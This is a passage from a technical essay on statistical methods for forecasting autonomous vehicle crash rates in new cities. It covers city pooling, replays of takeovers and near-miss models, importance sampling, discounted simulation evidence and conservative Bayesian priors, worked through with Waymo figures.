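where sᵢ is the weight, kᵢ the number of crashes and mᵢ the million miles in city i. Setting every weight to 1 gives complete pooling, and setting some to 0 leaves only the chosen comparison cities.

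Pooling all five of Waymo's areas gives a forecast for Denver of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Using only Phoenix and Austin gives 0.56, from 63 crashes in 113 million miles. Giving those two cities full weight and the other three areas half weight gives 0.64. All three forecasts are well inside the interval of 0.48 to 0.89 that partial pooling gave for a new city, so the choice of comparison cities hardly matters yet for Waymo's injury rate. It would matter more for a fleet whose rates varied more from city to city.

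The same crashes allow a small leave-one-city-out test. The table shows two forecasts of each city's injury crashes through June 2026, one based on the most similar other city according to Jang's groups and one based on the other three cities combined.

| City left out | Most similar city | Actual crashes | Forecast from most similar city | Forecast from other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Austin | 52 | 48 | 67 |
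| Austin | Phoenix | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Los Angeles | Austin | 58 | 35 | 40 |
| San Francisco | Los Angeles | 55 | 71 | 55 |

The most similar city gives a better forecast than the general average for Phoenix and Austin, but a worse one for Los Angeles and San Francisco. This suggests using a comparison city only when it is a close match. Phoenix and Austin have a similarity of 0.91, while Los Angeles has no match above 0.60. The general average is probably safer for a city like Los Angeles. But this rule is based on the same four results, so it needs testing on other cities.

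The features used to choose comparison cities should have a plausible effect on this fleet's crashes. Road speeds, the number of pedestrians and the share of driving done at night are reasonable candidates, and they should be measured where the fleet will drive instead of across the whole city. Land use is another candidate for forecasts of crash severity. Jiao and colleagues found that it predicted the severity of autonomous vehicle crashes in San Francisco better than intersections, building sizes, transit stops or nearby businesses did. That result covers one city and doesn't show that land use predicts how often crashes happen.

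With a dozen possible features and five cities, some combination will fit past crash rates almost perfectly by chance. The analyst should therefore choose two or three features before looking at the crash rates, and weight cities by similarity only if doing so gives a better leave-one-city-out score than the exchangeable forecast.

New cities offer a stronger test, because nobody can adjust a forecast to results that don't exist yet. Jang published forecasts for Miami and Denver. Waymo now carries passengers in both, and EVMagz lists Miami among its newer markets. Miami's interval is so wide that almost any result would fit it. Denver's forecast is easier to check. The chance of four or more reported crashes in the first million driverless miles there is 2% if the true rate is the published median of 0.98 per million miles, and 85% if it is 6. The crash reports will come from NHTSA, but the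 test can't begin until Waymo publishes its Denver mileage.

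## Adding near misses, simulation and supervised test drives

A fleet usually drives many supervised miles in a new city before its first rider-only mile. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* explains that Waymo starts with manual driving, then uses automated driving with a trained operator who can take over, and finally removes the operator. The supervised miles provide local evidence that other cities' records can't. But crashes during those miles are a poor guide to the driverless crash rate, because the operator is there to prevent them.

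An analyst can try to estimate the missing crashes by simulating what the car would have done without the operator, measuring how close it came to other road users, or running the software in simulated traffic. All three methods can produce a figure in crashes per million miles, but none is as reliable as a count of real crashes over the same distance.

### Replaying the moments when a person took over

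Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes a simulator that starts with the car's position and speed at the moment of the takeover and runs the same software version on the recorded sensor data. It then checks whether the car's simulated path overlaps anyone else's recorded path.

An overlap in the replay doesn't always mean the vehicles would have crashed, because the recorded car can't react to the simulated one. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator speeds up again after seeing that the pedestrian isn't crossing, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it. The simulator therefore replaces the other driver's recorded movements with a model of human reactions,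 which includes a response time and limits on braking and swerving. If the vehicles still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

Waymo applied this method to 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them supervised miles from 2019. It counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, or 7.7 per million miles. Eight of the 47 were more serious, with an actual or expected airbag deployment, and Waymo would have missed five of those eight if it had counted only actual contacts.

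More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies there were at least 27,000 takeovers. Nearly all were for reasons unrelated to safety. If the simulator had wrongly shown no contact for one takeover in a thousand, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found.

Waymo's published figures use a single predicted reaction for each road user, so each replay ends in either contact or no contact. The paper suggests that probabilities might work better, since a driver who was looking at a phone would react later than one who wasn't. The predicted rate would then be

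rate = (k + Σ pᵢ) / m

where k is the number of actual contacts, pᵢ the probability of contact after takeover i, and m the million miles driven. Suppose a fleet has one actual contact in 200,000 supervised miles, and three takeovers have contact probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected count is 2.2, or 11 contacts per million miles. Most of these would probably be minor, so the analyst would need a separate estimate for injuries.

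The main objection to using supervised miles is that operators take over when they see trouble coming, so the remaining automated miles are easier than average. Replaying every takeover in simulation puts the difficult moments back. In four of Waymo's simulated contacts, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car slowed for a right turn. The operator took over each time, so none of the actual crashes were of this kind.

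The correction is weaker when test drivers take over early, because the simulator has to predict all the traffic between the takeover and the potential conflict. If the simulation is accurate, the total of actual and simulated contacts shouldn't depend on how cautious the drivers are. A fleet operator could test this by comparing cautious and less cautious drivers on the same routes. A higher total for the cautious drivers would suggest that the simulator predicts too many crashes.

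### From near misses to contact

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a few hundred thousand miles can produce a useful number of them. The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car is 20 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second, the time to collision is two seconds. The analyst records the lowest value in each encounter, and a value of zero means contact.

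The basic calculation assumes that both road users keep a constant speed and direction. According to *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), this can lead to errors in assessing near misses in turns, and most studies leave out close calls with curbs and barriers. Newer versions use the vehicles' shapes and movements in two dimensions, which suits city junctions better.

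An older way to estimate a crash rate from near misses was to multiply their number by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses, but that ratio can differ from place to place. Extreme value theory instead uses the severity of the near misses to estimate how often one would end in a crash. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record.

The analyst chooses a threshold of d seconds and keeps only the encounters with a lower time to collision. A generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution, then describes how far below the threshold they fall. It has a scale σ, which measures the typical distance below the threshold, and a shape ξ, which controls how quickly the tail thins out. The probability that a near miss ends in contact is

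R = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

and the predicted rate is n × R / m, for n near misses in m million miles.

Suppose a fleet has 600 near misses below 1.5 seconds in 200,000 supervised miles, and the fitted values are σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2. Then R = 0.25^5, or about 0.001. The 600 near misses imply an expected 0.59 contacts, or 2.9 per million miles, even if the fleet has had none.

The predicted crash rate is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. With the same σ, a ξ of −0.15 raises the prediction to 12 contacts per million miles, and a ξ of −0.25 lowers it to 0.05. A negative ξ also means that no encounter can fall more than σ/|ξ| seconds below the threshold. If contact lies beyond that limit, the predicted crash rate is exactly zero.

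σ and ξ partly offset each other when an analyst fits them together, but the 95% interval in this example still runs from roughly 0.5 to 15 contacts per million miles. The 600 near misses therefore provide about as much information as one or two contacts. The calculation also assumes that the near misses are independent, so they provide even less information if several come from the same traffic jam.

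### How well near-miss forecasts have worked

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested the method on right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights. They observed each junction for eight hours, and at seven of them their estimates fell within the intervals from past crash counts. They calculated that matching the precision of four years of crash records would take three to six weeks of observation.

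A more recent test used simulated near misses. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated the morning rush hour five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated the drivers with a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, and did not adjust it for how people drive at those junctions. The table gives crashes per year at four of the junctions.

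| Junction | Actual crashes | 95% interval | Near-miss forecast, average of separate runs | Near-miss forecast, runs combined | Simulated crashes, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08 to 2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15 to 5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01 to 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The average of the separate runs fell within the interval at all five junctions, and the combined runs did so at three. This is a weak test, because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year for the separate runs and 0.56 for the combined runs, compared with 1.13 for predicting no crashes anywhere.

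The two forecasts use the same simulated traffic, but at junction b one is about 180 times the other. At junction c, the tail fitted to the combined runs ends before contact, so the forecast is zero crashes, although the junction had two in three years.

There may also be an error in the calculation. Liu and colleagues' printed formula leaves out n, the number of near misses. With their rounded parameters for the combined runs at junction d, one near miss in five hours would imply about six crashes a year, more than the published 2.11. The published forecasts therefore seem to leave out n as well, which would make them too low. Scaling a rush hour to all 8,760 hours of the year probably raises them, so their agreement with real crash counts may be partly luck.

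The last column shows why analysts extrapolate from simulated near misses instead of counting simulated crashes. One crash in five simulated hours at junction c is equivalent to 1,752 crashes a year. The model was trained on many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it could learn little about how crashes happen.

The same method can use data from autonomous vehicles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fits extreme value models to data from Waymo's sensors, and *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes similar work on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These studies estimate the crash risk on a stretch of road, not the crash rate of the car carrying the sensors.

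Near misses may also relate to crashes differently when a machine is driving. An ADS might pass close to a parked van because it has measured the gap precisely, which counts as a near miss but adds little danger. It might also fail to detect an object and hit it at full speed, and data on well-judged close passes would not show how often that happens. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that extreme value theory assumes a process smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved events. Detection failures may violate that assumption.

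Fitting the model to the fleet's own near misses avoids borrowing a ratio from human drivers, but it doesn't solve the detection problem. An operator can check the method in its existing cities by dividing the number of actual contacts by the number predicted from near misses. If the ratio is similar in several cities, the operator can use it to correct the forecast for a new one. The objection is probably weakest for crashes in which someone hits the fleet's car from behind, because the driver who has to react is human.

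### Oversampling dangerous situations

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then gives each crash less weight to compensate. The estimated probability of a crash is

p = (1/N) × Σ Iᵢ × f(xᵢ) / f*(xᵢ)

where N is the number of simulated encounters and Iᵢ is 1 if encounter i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The weight f/f* is the probability of that encounter in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

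*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) applied the method to car following, with a lead driver who brakes and accelerates harder than real drivers do. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) added an automatic search for the most useful way to make lane changes riskier.

Suppose other drivers cut in front of the car once every 100 miles in the new city, and 1% of these cut-ins are tight. The analyst simulates 10,000 cut-ins and makes half of them tight.

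| | Tight cut-ins | Ordinary cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the new city | 1% | 99% |
| Share in the simulation | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Simulated cut-ins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 50 | 0 |
| Weighted crashes | 1 | 0 |

The estimate is one crash in 10,000 cut-ins, which is one per million miles. Dividing the 50 crashes by the 10,000 simulated cut-ins without applying the weights would give an estimate 50 times too high. Without oversampling, the analyst would need about 500,000 simulated cut-ins to see 50 crashes.

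If tight cut-ins make up 3% of the total in the new city, the analyst can change the weight to 0.06 and get three crashes per million miles without rerunning the simulation. This is the same adjustment as reweighting scenarios, and it needs local shares from the same kind of data.

Oversampling tight cut-ins doesn't help much in estimating the risk of a crash in ordinary ones. A single crash in an ordinary cut-in would have added 1.98 to the weighted count and nearly tripled the estimate. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary cut-ins without a crash are still compatible with six crashes per million miles. The method works best when the analyst already knows which situations cause crashes, but for a mature ADS, the dangerous situation could be one that looks easy.

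### Waymo's approval criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a deployment. They include cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules and how often the cars get stuck. The fifth, "predicted collision risk", is the closest to a crash forecast for a new city. Waymo combines observed collisions with simulated collisions and near collisions from testing and past operations to predict the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. It then compares these predictions with an adjusted human benchmark.

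Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference from the benchmark, whether the new software does better than earlier releases, how the cars behave in particular kinds of interaction, and how large the planned deployment is.

Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets in the paper, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. An outsider therefore can't tell how far below the human benchmark a prediction has to be, how much weight a simulated collision gets, or how much good results on some criteria can offset a poor result on another. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single number, so the final decision depends partly on judgment.

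Waymo can limit an approval by capping the fleet's total mileage, giving a city fewer miles, or excluding a condition such as dense fog. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where the software may drive in the same intensity of rain, but one city gets more of it. Limiting the miles in a city limits how many crashes can happen before anyone finds out that the forecast was wrong, though it doesn't lower the crash rate there.

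### Testing against an attentive driver

Collision avoidance testing, the fourth criterion, examines how the software responds when someone else does something dangerous. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the conflict. No real driver is always that attentive. The model also gets the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, without having to choose in advance. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it was responding to another driver's mistake.

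Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries in each group of scenarios. It selects scenarios in which a faster or slower reaction would change the outcome, because crashes that are very easy or impossible to avoid wouldn't distinguish a good driver from a poor one.

This makes the test useful for comparing drivers, but the test doesn't give a crash rate. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues say that estimating an overall crash rate isn't the aim. If the software fails 2% of the scenarios, its crash rate could be high or low depending on how common the failed scenarios are. An analyst could add local frequencies, but would also need the easy scenarios that the test leaves out.

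The method does show how to prepare for a particular city. Before launching in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo compared recordings from both areas with those from its suburban service around Chandler, Arizona. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and fast scooters and skateboards passed close to the car 17 times as often. In San Francisco, groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common. Waymo added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

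Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track before each driverless launch. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does and the simulated car is usually level with or ahead of the real one. This is a sensible safeguard against optimistic simulation, but the track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't check the simulator's results for high-speed crashes between cars.

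### Predictions and later crash records

The best test of these methods is to compare the crash rate predicted before a launch with the rate observed afterward. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that its post-deployment data validate its predictions, but neither that article nor the paper by Favarò and colleagues gives the predicted and observed rates side by side.

In the Phoenix data from 2019 and 2020, eight actual or simulated airbag crashes in 6.1 million miles give a rate of 1.3 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.6. Waymo's driverless cars have since had between 0.23 and 0.32 airbag crashes per million miles in each of their five areas. The comparison is rough, but the early estimate was at least four times the later rate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

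The software improved greatly over those years, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the simulation. A fair test would compare the same kind of crash in the same city, with the same software release, before and after a launch. Waymo has launched in enough cities to publish a table of such comparisons, which would help regulators more than another description of the method.

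### The gap between simulation and road

Simulated crash rates can be far from those on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 test runs of the planning software in Autoware, an open-source ADS. The simulated car crashed 4,160 times per million miles, compared with 1.86 for the average human driver. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so sensor errors can't explain the gap. Without road data for the same software, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the planner and how much from the simulated traffic.

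Running a model of an ordinary human driver through the same simulation would help check the simulator. If the simulated human crashed 100 times per million miles instead of about two, the simulator would be making driving too dangerous. The ratio of the autonomous vehicle's simulated crash rate to the human's might still be useful, although an error in the simulated traffic could affect the two differently.

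Other simulators make crashes too rare. World models are neural networks that generate video of how a scene might continue, and the video sometimes omits a collision that should happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) starts the video half a second before a real accident and sorts the resulting failures. The other road user may change course or fade from view, the car may depart from its set path, or the scene may freeze. Each failure would remove a crash from the count even though the ADS did nothing to prevent it.

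One answer is to build simulated crashes from real ones. The CrashSim system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) models how a driver forms an intention, notices a risk and reacts in an emergency. Its crashes follow the stages of real crashes more closely than those generated by competing methods, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how often such crashes occur in the new city.

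*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce the mileage needed for road testing, using automatic emergency braking as an example. Every approach had missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace road tests.

### Simulating a city without local driving data

Simulated road users may also behave differently from those in the new city. Counterfactual replays limit this problem because they use real local traffic up to the takeover and simulate only the seconds after it. A full simulation has to model local behavior from the start.

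*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapts driving software to a new city using only the city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. The software first learned from human driving in one city. Copies of it then learned by driving among each other on simulated roads of the new city, while a penalty kept their driving close to the original human style.

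Wang and colleagues moved driving software from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. The software reached its goal in 42% of test scenes without adaptation and in over 90% with adaptation. A score for how closely its driving resembled that of local people rose from 0.68 to about 0.77. The researchers used Singapore recordings only to measure the results.

Since the copies also act as each other's traffic, the method could roughly simulate local road users in a city where nobody has recorded any. But it is still far from being able to forecast crashes. Each scene lasts nine seconds, or about 0.05 miles at 20 mph, so one crash per million miles would mean one crash in 20 million scenes. A test with 800 scenes is too small to measure that rate, and a failure rate of several percent would hide it. A map also can't show whether local drivers run red lights.

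Traffic engineers can use more local data before a fleet arrives by simulating the city's traffic. In her thesis, *Multilevel crash risk assessment under autonomous vehicle integration*, Oikonomou (2026) simulated 3.2 square kilometers of central Athens using data from traffic detectors, camera counts of pedestrians and bus timetables. She gave each simulated conflict a crash probability based on time to collision. The simulated autonomous vehicles used average settings from earlier studies, so the results describe a generic vehicle. To assess a particular company, a regulator would need to run that company's software in the simulation.

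### Giving simulated evidence a discount

The gamma-Poisson model can include this evidence as a discounted crash count. If the prior is worth a crashes in b million miles, and supervised or simulated driving gives s crashes in v million miles, the estimate is

(a + δs) / (b + δv)

where δ is a discount between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a power prior. The published methods described here don't supply a value for δ, so the analyst has to choose one and explain it.

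One way is to start with the typical error of the simulation. If its predictions are usually off by a proportion τ even after a very long run, then a reasonable discount is

δ = 1 / (1 + sτ²)

If the error is 50%, τ is 0.5, and no amount of simulation can be worth more than 1/τ², or four, real crashes. The next table starts with a prior worth 10 injury crashes in 15 million miles, or 0.67 per million. This is roughly the prior from Waymo's first four cities after doubling the standard deviation between cities. The evidence added to this prior is invented.

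| Evidence added | Injury crashes | Million miles | Discount | Estimate at full weight | Estimate after discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised miles with replays | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Simulated miles | 24 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| A hundred times as many simulated miles | 2,400 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 1.20 | 0.76 |

At full weight, a long enough simulation would outweigh all of the fleet's driving on real roads. With the discount, the second and third rows have almost the same effect, because running a biased simulator for longer doesn't remove the bias. If the typical error were as large as the gap between Waymo's early airbag estimate and its later record, the simulation would count for less than half a real crash.

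When the simulation produces no crashes, setting s to zero would give a discount of 1 and count every simulated mile in full. The analyst should instead calculate δ from the number of crashes that the prior would predict over the simulated distance. For 20 million miles at 0.67 crashes per million, that is 13 crashes, which gives a discount of 0.23.

The analyst must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Replaying logs from Phoenix adds little independent information if Phoenix's crashes are already in the prior. A near-miss forecast and replays from the same supervised miles also overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate records. The outcomes being combined must also match. Most of Waymo's 47 early contacts would not have injured anyone, so adding all of them to a prior for injury crashes would greatly overstate the new city's injury risk.

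## Choosing a prior that does not overstate safety

A discount limits how far simulation can move a prior, but the analyst still has to defend the prior itself, because with few local miles the estimate depends mostly on it. Suppose a fleet has driven its first million miles in a new city without an injury crash. The table shows the results under three priors, with rates per million miles.

| Prior | What it assumes | Average rate | 95% upper limit | Probability that the rate is below 1 |
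|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, gamma(1, 0) | All rates are equally likely | 1.0 | 3.0 | 63% |
| Jeffreys, gamma(0.5, 0) | Rates near zero are likelier | 0.5 | 1.9 | 84% |
| Pooled, gamma(10, 15) | The city resembles earlier ones | 0.63 | 0.98 | 96% |

The pooled prior, from the last example, is equivalent to having observed 10 crashes in 15 million miles. A regulator who requires a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 crash per million miles would approve the fleet under this prior and refuse it under the other two. But the pooled prior already gave a probability of 93% before any local driving, so the million local miles added only three percentage points.

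The flat and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance. The flat prior gives the same upper limit as the rule of three. Unlike the flat prior, the Jeffreys prior gives the same answer whether the analyst works in crashes per mile or miles per crash. It also puts more probability near zero, so an upper limit of 1 crash per million miles takes 1.9 million crash-free miles, compared with 3.0 million under the flat prior, though no evidence about the fleet supports the lower mileage. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until the field agrees on a standard way to turn earlier knowledge into a prior.

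The pooled prior uses evidence, but it also contains claims that nobody has checked. It implies a 90% probability that the rate is at most 0.95, which an analyst might defend from the records of other cities. It also implies that the chance of a rate above 1.5 is only about one in 900. That figure comes from the shape of the gamma curve, and data from five cities can't support a statement that precise.

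### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference drops the curve and keeps only the beliefs that an assessor can defend. Researchers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactor protection software, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted it to vehicles that do sometimes crash. The assessor states two beliefs:

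- With confidence θ, the crash rate is at or below a target ε.
- The rate cannot be below some floor, because a tire can burst at speed however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method searches them for the one that gives the least support to the claim being tested, that the rate is below some limit p. The limit has to be higher than the target.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates. One of them, x₁, lies between the floor and the target and has probability θ. The other, x₂, lies above the limit and has probability 1 − θ. After k crashes in m million miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

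θL(x₁) / (θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₂)), where L(x) = x^k × e^(−xm)

The original theorem uses a crash probability per mile, but this makes no practical difference when crashes are rare. If there have been no crashes, the worst prior sets x₁ equal to the target and x₂ just above the limit, because these values make a fleet that meets the target as hard as possible to tell apart from one that fails.

Suppose an assessor keeps only one statement from the pooled prior, that the rate is at most 0.95 per million miles with 90% confidence. After the million crash-free miles, confidence in a rate below 1 is 90.4%, compared with 96% under the full gamma curve. The difference comes entirely from the curve's shape. Confidence is 99% for the less demanding claim that the fleet has fewer injury crashes than Austin's human drivers, who have 3.25 per million miles.

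### Why it can need fewer miles than a classical test

For a fleet with no crashes, the formula can be rearranged to give the mileage needed for confidence c:

m = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers, for which a classical test needs 275 million miles without a death. The limit was the human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target was a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the fleet meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

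The difference comes from the assessors' starting odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The first assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. The second starts at 1 to 9, so the driving has to raise the odds by a factor of 171. A classical test does not use prior beliefs. In this example it requires the same mileage as an assessor would need starting from slightly less than even odds.

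If the limit is less than about a third above the target, even the 90% confident assessor needs more miles than the classical test requires. If the limit is at or below the target, no amount of crash-free driving is enough, because the assessor never stated a reason to believe the rate is that low.

These savings disappear after a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many miles a fleet with one death would need to drive to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. The flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles and the worst-case prior 3.88 billion, even with 90% confidence in the target. With 43 deaths and a limit of 0.87, the requirements are 6.4 billion and 79 billion miles.

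The floor causes much of this increase. When there has been a death, the worst prior puts the good fleet at the floor instead of the target, and Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in 10^15 miles. A fleet that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the fleet being assessed is the bad one. Raising the floor to one death in 10^12 miles would reduce the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. With a floor of zero, one death would permanently reduce the confidence to zero. After the first serious crash, the floor therefore needs as much justification as the target.

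Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how many more tests this caution requires for software that acts only when called on. An assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 successful tests to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 calls. They then kept only three probabilities from that flat prior and searched for the worst prior that matched them. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where they divided the range of failure rates. Both priors share those three probabilities, so the roughly tenfold increase comes from dropping the flat prior's other assumptions.

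### Proven in use, somewhere else

So far the calculation has used miles from one city, but a fleet entering a new city has driven most of its miles elsewhere. Other industries have the same problem. A "proven in use" argument uses a system's record of past service as evidence that it is safe, and European railways use the phrase "globally at least equivalent" for a new system that should be no less safe than an old one. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 allows past service as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under that rule, miles driven in Phoenix could not be used as evidence of safety in Denver. Salako and colleagues object that small changes rarely make a reliable system unreliable, so the old record is still relevant, though less than it would be for an identical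 system in identical conditions.

The assessor adds a third belief to express how relevant the evidence from old city A is to new city B. This belief, held with confidence φ, is that the fleet's crash rate in B is no higher than in A. The assessor also has confidence θ that the fleet meets the target in A. The worst-case prior in the 2020 paper puts all its probability on three points.

| Rate in old city A | Rate in new city B | Probability before any driving |
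|---|---|---|
| At the target | At the target | φ + θ − 1 |
| Just above the limit | Just above the limit | 1 − θ |
| At the floor | Just above the limit | 1 − φ |

The fleet then drives a million miles in city A and b million in city B without a crash. With a floor close to zero, the lowest possible confidence that city B's rate is below the limit is

G / (G + H + K)

where G = (φ + θ − 1) × e^(−ε(a+b)), H = (1 − θ) × e^(−p(a+b)) and K = (1 − φ) × e^(−pb).

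Crash-free miles in city A quickly shrink H, the case in which the fleet is bad everywhere. They don't affect K, because a fleet at the floor in city A would have a clean record there anyway, so only miles in the new city can reduce K.

Zhao and colleagues worked through this with the same death rates as before, 90% confidence in the target, and 69 million miles without a death in city A. If the assessor is certain that city B is no worse than city A, the fleet needs no further miles in city B. With 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and with 80% it needs about 170 million. If the assessor instead ignored city A and was 90% confident that city B met the target, 69 million miles there would be enough, less than half as many as in the 80% case. Zhao and colleagues explain that believing city B is no worse than city A is a weaker belief than being directly confident in city B.

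A longer clean record in the old city can even reduce confidence that the fleet is safe in the new one. In one case that Salako and colleagues calculated, with φ at 95%, confidence peaked when the fleet had driven 460 million miles in city A and then fell. A longer clean record makes it more probable that city A's rate is at the floor, and the worst-case prior pairs that floor with a rate just over the limit in the new city. Hardly anyone would believe in this pairing, but none of the stated beliefs rules it out. Salako and colleagues treat an absurd worst case as a reason to look for a missing belief.

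### How doubt caps the benefit of old miles

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the paradox with a belief they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that city B is no worse than city A, whatever city A's true rate is. Learning that the fleet is excellent in city A then no longer makes city B look worse by comparison.

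With a very long crash-free record in the old city, the lowest possible confidence in the new one becomes

φe^(−εb) / (φe^(−εb) + (1 − φ)e^(−pb))

This is the one-city formula with φ in place of θ, and it equals φ before the first mile in city B. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new city is no worse therefore needs miles there to become more than 90% confident, even after a billion miles in the old city.

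Believing in unconditional improvement requires a stronger argument. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of engineers adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. This supports the belief because the new version should fail only where the old one did, however reliable the old one was. Building a replacement by a better method doesn't support it, because the engineers know only that such replacements are usually better, and this one could be an exception.

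The closest equivalent for a change of city is an argument that Salako and colleagues make about stress testing. If the fleet's crash rate in each scenario is the same in both cities, and the old city has a larger share of the scenarios in which the fleet crashes most, then the overall rate must be lower in the new city, whatever the individual rates are. An operator moving from a dense, hilly city to a suburban grid might be able to make this case, but one moving in the other direction could not. The remaining doubt is the chance that the analyst has ranked the scenarios wrongly, or that drivers in the new city make the same scenario more dangerous.

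### From Los Angeles to Atlanta

Waymo has had no crashes with a serious injury or death in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles or 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. The Atlanta record alone is too short to show that Waymo's rate there is below the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that Waymo meets a target of 0.02 per million miles in Los Angeles, and has confidence φ in unconditional improvement from Los Angeles to Atlanta. The table gives the resulting confidence that Waymo's serious crash rate in Atlanta is below the human benchmark, treating the Los Angeles record as very long.

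| Confidence that Atlanta is no worse (φ) | Before any Atlanta miles | After 8.6 million crash-free miles | Crash-free Atlanta miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 14.7 million |
| 70% | 70% | 93% | 10.5 million |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 3.7 million |
| 99% | 99% | 99.8% | None |

A classical test needs 13.6 million miles by the rule of three. Using the Los Angeles record can therefore save nearly 10 million miles, but only if the assessor is 90% sure that Atlanta is no worse. If the assessor gives that even odds, the method needs slightly more miles than the classical test.

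If the assessor holds only the weaker form of the belief, with φ at 90%, confidence after the Atlanta miles is 92%. It would have been 96% with no Los Angeles miles, and would have peaked at 97% with about 10 million Los Angeles miles. Whether the result passes a 95% test therefore depends on which of two beliefs the assessor holds, even though they sound almost the same.

A prior nearer 70% seems easier to defend than one of 90%. Waymo's injury crash rates in the two cities are similar, but human drivers have serious crashes about one and a half times as often in Atlanta, which weakens the argument that its streets are no more dangerous. With a prior near 70%, the present record falls just short of 95%.

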